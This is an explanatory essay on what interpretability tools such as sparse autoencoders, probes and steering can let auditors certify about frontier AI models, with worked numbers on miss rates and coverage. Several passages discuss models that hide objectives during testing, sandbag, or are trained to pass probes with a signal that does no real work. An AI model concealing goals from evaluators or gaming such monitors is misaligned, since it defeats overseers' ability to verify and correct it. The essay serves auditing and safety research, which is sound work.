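# What interpretability tools can and cannot show an auditor about a frontier AI model

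## How the tools work and what certifying a model would mean

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Most safety testing works from outside the model. Testers send it prompts, read its answers and count the bad ones. An interpretability researcher instead records the numbers the model computes while producing an answer and tries to work out what they represent. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

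*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, defines an audit as a third party using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. "Frontier" here covers any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art. For more demanding audits, it proposes white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers the model computes from a given text) as well as its inputs and outputs. An auditor with such access can collect many measurements, but it is much less clear which claims about the model those measurements would justify certifying.

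### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017.

A transformer first looks up a list of numbers for each token. The list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96), each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads, each of which takes a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier tokens. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each token separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number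 through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers in the middle of the MLP are its neurons.

Neither part overwrites its input. Each adds its result to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step, the equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give for one layer come down to two additions:

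$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{old}} + \text{Attention}(\text{this token and all earlier ones})$$

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

Here, "activation" means the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In a large model, it can contain tens of thousands of numbers. An auditor with white-box access can print all of them, but they come without labels.

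### Why single neurons are hard to read

One way to study a model is to examine its neurons one at a time to see what each responds to. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many are what researchers call polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars.

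The most influential explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations, not as single neurons. A direction that represents one concept is called a feature. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network that tolerates some overlap can therefore store far more features than it has neurons.

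In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to encode five features in two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, using two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

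Superposition causes interference between features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which makes the answer exact. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel out and the activation is zero, just as it is when none is active. No method of reading the activation can then distinguish the two cases. Superposition still works because most features are rarely active and seldom active at the same time.

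Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Bereska and Gavves list other ways polysemantic neurons could arise. The features might be at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons, or noise during training might spread one feature over several neurons. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition occurs in real networks or is merely a useful assumption. Much of the interpretability toolkit still depends on the superposition hypothesis.

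### The sparse autoencoder

If features outnumber neurons, a researcher needs a way to find the feature directions from the activations alone. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that does this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the version that Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

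$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $e_i$ is a learned list of weights for feature $i$, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The decoder then builds a copy of the activation out of the feature directions $d_i$, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

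$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the penalty.

To illustrate the two terms, this invented example uses an activation of three numbers, $x$ = (3.2, 5.1, 1.8), and a dictionary of four features, each with a direction of length 1. For simplicity, the encoder weights equal the directions and $c$ is zero.

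| Feature | Direction | Raw reading | With offset and ReLU | Contribution to the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 6.0 | 6.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 | (3.0, 4.0, 0) |
| Text in French | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 4.5 | 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0 | (0, 1.2, 1.6) |
| Computer code | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 1.48 | 1.48 − 2.0 is negative, so 0 | none |
| Legal language | (0, 0, 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 − 2.0 is negative, so 0 | none |

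The copy is (3.0, 5.2, 1.6), five parts "bridge" and two parts "French". The raw readings are too high because the two directions overlap, and the offsets subtract the excess. The error is (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), with a squared length of 0.09. With $\lambda$ set at 1, the loss is 0.09 + 7 = 7.09. A fifth feature pointing exactly along the error could remove it, but it would need an activity of 0.3, which would raise the loss to 7.30. The sparsity penalty therefore favors leaving small errors unexplained. Researchers report the quality of the copies over many activations as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for perfect copies and 0 for copies no better than always guessing the mean.

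Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

Training produces features without labels. A person or another language model proposes a label after looking at the texts on which a feature is active, and the label then needs testing. Templeton and colleagues tested the labels of four features chosen because they looked easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activating examples per feature matched the proposed label. The text matched the label when the feature was strongly active. When the bridge feature was less active, the text was sometimes about other bridges or tourist sights.

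### Probes, steering and two newer tools

An SAE looks for whatever features there are. A probe starts from the other end, with one property chosen in advance. The researcher collects texts, labels each as having the property or not, records the model's activations, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. A linear probe uses the formula

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ is a learned list of weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe raises a flag when $p$ exceeds a threshold that the researcher sets.

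Probes take little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues identify two weaknesses. A probe can find only a property that someone has already thought of and defined well enough to label. It also detects only correlation, so it may accurately predict a property from activations that play no part in producing the model's answer.

A low score is hard to interpret too. Shi and colleagues imagine two independent on-off features that share a single number, one pushing it up to 1 and the other down to −1. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are, but a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare enough. An auditor who tried only a linear probe could wrongly conclude that the model holds no clear record of either feature.

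Steering tests whether a direction causally affects a model's behaviour. While the model is running, the researcher either adds a direction $v$ to the activation, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha v$, or subtracts the part of the activation along $v$, then checks whether the behaviour changes. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on a "refusal direction" that is causally important when chat models refuse harmful requests. Overlap between directions makes steering less precise too. In the example above, removing everything along the "French" direction takes away 4.5 units, although French accounts for only 2 in the dictionary, and most of the other 2.5 come from the bridge.

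In circuit tracing, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a sparse approximation, called a cross-layer transcoder, and study the resulting replacement model. They produce an attribution graph, which shows how features in the replacement model lead to one output token on one prompt. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

Text readouts describe an activation in ordinary sentences, without a dictionary of features. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model turns the activation into text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. The description's score depends on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original.

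### Four statements an auditor might sign

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, and the level of assurance as how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. Evidence from inside a model could support at least four kinds of claim: that a named property is present, that a monitor catches a stated share of cases, that a named property is absent, or that the explanation of the model is complete. Every claim has to specify the model version and set-up it covers, because the same weights can behave differently with another system prompt, other tools or looser filters.

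**A named property is present.** This asks the least, since one well-tested instance settles it. For a dangerous capability the auditor may not need interpretability at all. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, class behavioural tests as sufficient there, and reasonably so, because a model that performs the task evidently can. For an internal property, the wording has to match the test. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

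- some decoder predicts the feature better with the activation than without it;
- a decoder of a stated type reads the feature accurately;
- the researcher has recovered the feature's actual direction;
- the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation;
- intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway;
- the account correctly predicts the results of new experiments, inside the model and in its behaviour.

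A successful probe supports a claim near the top of that list, but a claim about what the model does with the feature needs an intervention. This distinction matters most when the feature has an alarming label. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without lying. An auditor could certify from that evidence that the model represents deception. Certifying that it deceives users would require actual deceptive answers, and attributing those answers to the feature would require showing that they change when the feature is removed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, reaches a similar conclusion about work on refusal, that findings about particular model families can suggest what to test next but do not certify a model's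 overall safety.

**A monitor catches a stated share of cases.** This statistical claim requires both a miss rate, which is the share of real problems that the tool fails to flag, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but increases false positives, so neither rate means much alone. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is a miss rate of 1–5%. At those rates, a monitor checking a million responses, 100 of them deceptive, would catch 95 to 99 of the deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The auditor therefore has to state both error rates and how common the problem is in real use. The test cases also need reliable labels, and they must closely resemble the cases the monitor will be used on,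 because the rates hold only for the kind of data that produced them.

**A named property is absent.** The usual evidence for this claim is that investigators looked for a problem and found none. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot support the claim for something like a hidden objective, because a model that conceals the objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They consider evidence from inside the model necessary, but not yet mature enough to support the claim on its own.

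How much a null result is worth depends on the method's miss rate. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10% before looking, and the method wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the method misses half of all hidden objectives, a null result lowers the chance only to about 5.5%. If it misses 5%, a null result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. The auditor cannot do this calculation if nobody has measured the miss rate. Measuring it requires models with known flaws, which in practice are planted-behaviour models that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden flaw. The measured rate applies to a real model only to the extent that real flaws resemble planted ones.

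A more ambitious approach, called enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model and check the whole list to show that certain mechanisms do not exist. Elhage and colleagues proposed it in their work on superposition. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model whose full list contains nothing related to bioweapons, which would make it fair to predict that the model cannot help anyone build a bioweapon. This argument works only if the list is complete. If a dictionary leaves part of each activation in the error term, researchers cannot use it to rule out a mechanism in that part.

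**The explanation of the model is complete.** To support this claim, the auditor would need the inventory of features and also an account of how the weights compute one feature from another, which an SAE does not provide. Nothing that matters to the model's behaviour could be left in an error term. The explanation would also have to correctly predict what the model does under conditions that nobody used in building it, and Elhage and colleagues add that it must hold over the full range of inputs, including unfamiliar ones. The strictest form of such a claim is a mathematical proof that a model satisfies some property on every input in a given range. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues cited proofs of this kind, achieved with great difficulty, about the accuracy of a single-layer transformer trained on an artificial task.

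## What audit proposals ask interpretability to show

The case for letting auditors look inside models began as an argument about access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had only black-box access (they could send prompts and read the outputs). They argued that testing a finite number of prompts can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none.

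White-box access would also let an auditor search for attacks mathematically instead of by trial and error, fine-tune the model to bring out dormant capabilities, and study its internal workings. Only the last of these depends on interpretability tools.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, to illustrate what interpretability tools might add. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Black-box tests can only provide examples in which it answers both the same way. If a classifier trained on the model's activations could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

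This claim that a specific property is absent rests on a probe failing to find it. As the last section showed, a linear probe can fail even when the information is there. A successful probe is also limited evidence of pandering, because a capable model will probably represent a political view that the user has just stated, whether or not it panders to it.

### How much access, and for what

Two years later, evaluators' access was still limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each giving more information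 about the model than the one before: black-box, grey-box (a limited view of the internals) and white-box. They would consider white-box access when a model is a step change in capability or when the decision to deploy it depends on the evaluation.

Audit proposals ask for deeper access mainly because evaluators who have it should miss fewer dangerous capabilities. Finding those capabilities requires better tests, but not necessarily an explanation of how the model works.

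The term "grey-box" is ambiguous in an audit contract. Both papers use it for access that might include some activations or only the probabilities of output tokens. An auditor needs activations to run a probe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (lead author Miles Brundage of the auditing organisation AVERI) gives interpretability a more explicit role. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust.

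| Level | Access to the model | Role of the internals | Example of a conclusion | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box, to several versions | None stated | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably assists with novel cyberattacks | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box, with safeguards removable | Help to investigate sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and other behaviours that are hard to detect | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
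| AAL-3 | White-box, to all models | "Comprehensive interpretability research" | Computing records show no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings | Nothing further stated | Hardware checks and tamper-evident logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning | Possibly late 2027 |

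The proposal does not specify what the "comprehensive" research at AAL-3 should establish. None of the four example conclusions is about a model's internals, and interpretability is not among the six research priorities listed for making the top two levels feasible. An auditor could meet the requirement as written by doing extensive research, regardless of the results.

Yet *Frontier AI Auditing* also expects that auditors will eventually have to rule out sophisticated deception by the AI system itself as well as by the company, which is the hardest kind of absence claim. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so for now it needs the tools, at most, to help catch a model that underperforms on purpose.

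### From a brain scan to a refusal test

The most ambitious goal comes from Anthropic, a developer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei, who heads the company, wrote that it hopes in the long run to be able to do a "brain scan" of an AI model. The scan would have a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, as a doctor might use MRI.

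Anthropic's stated goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the terms of the last section, this is a claim that a monitor catches a stated share of cases, extended to a long and open-ended list of problems. Checking whether Anthropic had met the goal would require knowing the interpretability scan's miss rate. For a clean scan to reassure anyone, it would also have to support claims that problems are absent. Amodei's forecast was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

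He also set a condition that interpretability should work like a hidden exam, independent of the training that might teach a model merely to appear aligned. In his view, developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a model directly on the tools' output, and should not consult the tools too often while adjusting one training run, because each use makes the test a little less independent. An auditor relying on a scan would need to know how the developer had used the same tools beforehand.

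In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), from the company Lexsi Labs, want developers to build inspection into the model from the start. They propose "audit hooks" that produce unalterable logs tracing specific outputs to the internal pathways behind them. Auditors, certifiers, insurers and corporate buyers could use these logs. Making the logs trustworthy for all of a model's outputs would need a nearly complete explanation of the model. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the tools do not yet scale to frontier models, and warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny.

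Seth and Sankarapu, two of the same authors, asked for much less in May 2026. They first compare 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they estimate the difference between the access a verifier would need and what independent evaluators routinely get, which they call the "audit gap". By their coding, sixteen of the 21 are partly checkable if developers grant more access under controlled conditions. Another three would need access that verifiers do not have at scale. Singapore's AI Verify gets the best rating because many of its claims concern things like bias and robustness that ordinary tests can measure. The remaining entry, a UN resolution, has no rating.

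The coding involves a good deal of interpretation. California's SB-53, one of the three worst-rated entries, requires frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks and accepts their own tests and documents as evidence. Seth and Sankarapu rate it badly because they think a meaningful report depends on facts, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that this evidence cannot establish. A company could comply fully with the law and still not establish them. Seth and Sankarapu concede that their ratings are partly normative, that they checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text, and that regulators may have deliberately required a sound process instead of a verified outcome. The comparison therefore shows more about what it would take to verify the safety properties Seth and Sankarapu read into the rules than about what the rules require.

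Their remedy is a voluntary pilot. The developer first makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", for example that it refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. Alongside the usual refusal statistics, it supplies three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt falls under the claim, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 (the AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one);
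- an activation-patching experiment, which swaps activations between two runs of the model, to identify components whose removal sharply reduces refusals, by at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the mechanism emerged during that training.

An independent verifier then reproduces each result inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret. The verifier or another independent body sets the minimum thresholds in advance so the developer cannot negotiate them down. The developer and verifier agree on a computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and the verifier publishes the outcome even if it cannot reproduce the evidence.

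The probe threshold is less demanding than it sounds. If the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of exactly 0.95 detects only about half of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. To certify a monitor, an auditor would have to specify acceptable false-positive and false-negative rates directly.

The pilot also doesn't match the argument for it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that governance most needs internal evidence for claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective. But their pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, and the bioweapons example concerns the presence of both a behaviour, refusal, and a particular mechanism that supports it. To extend the pilot to hidden objectives, someone would have to supply test cases with known answers.

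In the near term, the proposal is limited to models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Secure enclaves cannot yet host full patching experiments on models of 405 billion parameters or more without prohibitive overhead, and the before-and-after comparison requires a version of the model that developers may not want to share. The most serious objection, according to the paper, is that a probe or patching result could be perfectly reproducible without identifying the mechanism that keeps the model safe. Agreement among three kinds of evidence is meant to reduce this risk. If the pilot cannot make the evidence reproducible enough, the paper recommends that governments narrow the safety claims they ask for. Its position would also change if pilots over two or three years showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned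 ones.

### Checking the explanations themselves

Auditors also need a way to judge whether an interpretability result is sound. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Martian, want researchers to build a public platform for replications, criticism and negative results, and to use what they learn there to develop shared standards.

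They sketch two tools for judging claims about circuits, the sets of components that researchers believe carry out a task. One grades claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. It produces a score between 0 and 1 from evidence about whether the circuit can do the task alone, how large the circuit is, and how much performance drops when each connection is removed. Cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60 divide the scores into grades from A to E.

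The other is a ten-item checklist. It covers whether the circuit is sufficient, necessary and small, whether the result holds on new data, and whether the researchers intervened on the circuit and compared it with a null baseline. In the paper's example, an explanation of a toy language task passed eight items. It failed the other two because it did not report repeats with different random seeds or what happened when several components were equally good candidates for removal.

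A language model fills in this checklist by reading the written explanation, without rerunning any experiments. A pass means the explanation reports the right kinds of evidence. This is useful for screening, but it doesn't check whether the evidence is sound.

In a hypothetical medical audit from the same paper, researchers claim to have found the components that let a model recognise descriptions of possible heart attacks. The auditors inspect the data, repeat part of the experiment with new random seeds and get similar results. This replication does not expose the study's error, which is that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the model's preference for "urgent" over "not urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, so the auditors reject the claim.

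Even an A for minimality would apply to only one explanation of one behaviour. It could strengthen a claim that a particular mechanism is present, but would provide little evidence about the rest of the model. Lan and colleagues also caution against relying on such standards until they have been refined in practice, and note that exhaustive checks may require too much computing power on frontier models.

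### The case for leaving interpretability out for now

Some people who want more interpretability have good arguments against requiring it in audits. In 2025, Amodei opposed a law that would make companies examine their models with interpretability tools, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. His objection applies to AAL-3, which does not define the "comprehensive" research it calls for.

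Many audit questions do not need interpretability tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work whatever the model's internal design, and their results reflect how the system behaves. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural evidence is enough for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability. For worries about hidden motives, they discuss control protocols, which are meant to limit the harm a model can do whether or not it is misaligned. These protocols provide assurance about the safeguards around the model rather than the model itself.

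Requiring interpretability evidence could also weaken that evidence. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to produce a neat internal signal that passes the probe but plays no real part in keeping the model safe. A published threshold that every release must meet would encourage the repeated use that Amodei advises against. And if the tools are unreliable, a clean result could create false confidence. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply prompted by Amodei's essay, disputes the view, which its author once held, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems.

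These are good reasons not to make an audit depend on a particular interpretability result, but much weaker reasons to deny auditors access to the model's internals, since auditors can use the same access for stronger attacks and fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors this access while the developer keeps control of the weights, such as an interface that runs the auditor's analyses remotely or a secure room on the developer's premises. They also warn that early auditing norms tend to persist. If contracts and rules provide only black-box access while the tools are immature, auditors may still lack the access they need once the tools improve.

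## How much of a model sparse autoencoders account for

An auditor who searches a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features to rule something out needs to know how much of the model those features cover. Researchers measure coverage in three ways: how closely the SAE's reconstructions match the original activations, how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructions replace those activations, and how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts equally poorly. The same SAE can seem much more complete by one measure than by another.

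### Variance explained

With $\bar{x}$ as the mean activation, the formula for the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Templeton and colleagues reported that each of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

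Some SAEs score far higher without accounting for much more of the model. The formula weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and in many models one direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. A handful of extremely large values cause this. They appear on a few tokens and make the attention heads attend to those tokens, and they can be nearly the same whatever the text is about.

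An SAE copies this dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies elsewhere. If $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

$$1 - \text{FVE} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained share of everything else}$$

Across the models they compared, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) can still be close to 1, because it also counts the dominant direction, whose share of the total variance is $w$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 0.999, so SAEs that left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained had an FVE of 0.9996. In GPT-2, $w$ is 0.97, and an SAE that left 14% of the remaining variance unexplained had an FVE of 0.996.

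These dictionaries were small, with only four features for each dimension of the activation, and larger ones would probably do better. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the remaining error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, to about 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models tested. The distortion is milder in some dictionaries released by other researchers. In Gemma Scope 2, a set for Google's Gemma models, the error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall error. In other sets, normalising the activations reduces the effect substantially. An auditor given a single FVE should still ask for the figure without the dominant direction.

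### Running the model on the copy

Variance is also a poor guide to which parts of an activation the model uses. To test whether the SAE's copy preserves those parts, researchers run the model up to one layer, replace the activation there with the copy, run the later layers, and measure how well the model predicts the next token. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

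Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called "loss recovered", by comparing it with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{copy}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The baseline for this score zeroes the residual stream halfway through the model, which destroys everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any copy looks good by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called it impossible to judge a reconstruction from this score without further information. In an example from a reply in the thread, the original loss is 2, the loss with the copy is 3 and the loss with zeros is 13. The SAE has then recovered 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, but the typical probability of the correct token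 has fallen from 13.5% to 5%.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more demanding measure. It estimates how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Researchers can read this off a curve, because loss falls predictably as training compute increases. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations there, and GPT-4 with the SAE inserted matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

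Both figures can be true because the last small reductions in loss take the most training compute. The table below uses an invented curve, $L = 1.5 + 0.5\,r^{-0.15}$, where $r$ is the share of the original model's training compute. It keeps the loss of 13 for zeroed activations.

| Share of original compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.05 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 2.21 | 98.1% |
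| 1% | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.91 | 91.7% |

On this curve, an SAE can recover more than 90% of the loss and still leave the model performing only as well as one trained with a thousandth of the compute.

GPT-4's 10% was the best result Bushnaq knew of in 2024. He guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10%, or worse, though he had found it hard to convert most papers' results to this measure. Leo Gao, the lead author of the GPT-4 work, agreed in the thread that the zero baseline gives "misleadingly big numbers". The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda also agreed with the criticism, but pointed out that the right compute curve for a given model is usually hard to find. Loss recovered is still used. In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reported scores of about 0.94 to 0.98 for dictionaries with roughly 1,100 to 2,000 features active at once.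 On the invented curve, those scores would correspond to about 0.4% to 9% of the original compute.

The 10% compute figure for GPT-4 is not the share of the model that the SAE explains. It could overstate that share because, as Bushnaq noted, a large model might lose most of its internal mechanisms and still predict common tokens well. The test also covers only one layer, on passages of 64 tokens, and inserting SAEs at several layers could degrade predictions further. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a good explanation either, since a "dictionary" that listed the activation's own numbers would score perfectly on all three measures and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues reported that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond to a single clear concept.

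### Concepts without a feature

Another way to check coverage is to choose concepts that appear in the model's answers and look for matching features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. To search for each concept's feature, they gave the model a prompt about the concept, took the five most active features on the last token and had Claude describe what each responded to. A human then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept.

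Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it came up in the training text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had a feature, but rarely mentioned ones usually did not. The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods. A concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one mention per *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of working features in the dictionary. The largest dictionary nominally had 34 million features, but only about 12 million worked. The other 65% were "dead", meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

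By this rule, finding a dedicated feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working features. Specialised knowledge, such as facts about an obscure pathogen or exploit, is probably rare in the training text, so an auditor who found no dedicated feature for it would have only weak evidence that the model lacks that knowledge. The copy might also carry the information through a combination of features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City, even if no single feature does.

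### What is left over

Larger dictionaries contain more concepts and copy the model's activations more accurately, but they may never remove the error completely. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted their GPT-4 measurements much better if it levelled off above zero error. In their formula, this floor is about $0.267\,k^{-0.085}$ of the variance, where $k$ is the number of features active per token. The floor is therefore 20% with 32 active features and 18% with 128. With 128 active features and a dictionary of 16 million, the predicted total error is about 23%, so adding more features to the dictionary would remove less than a quarter of it. The floor is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues could only suggest possible causes, such as unstructured noise in the activations or structure that SAEs are not built to capture. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries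 to reach the same error, which makes frontier models harder to cover.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error of released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation, then tested it on activations they had not used for fitting. The formula predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the model, layer and dictionary, which would not be possible if the error were random noise. A similar formula predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's size from token to token. SAEs with larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as those with smaller ones.

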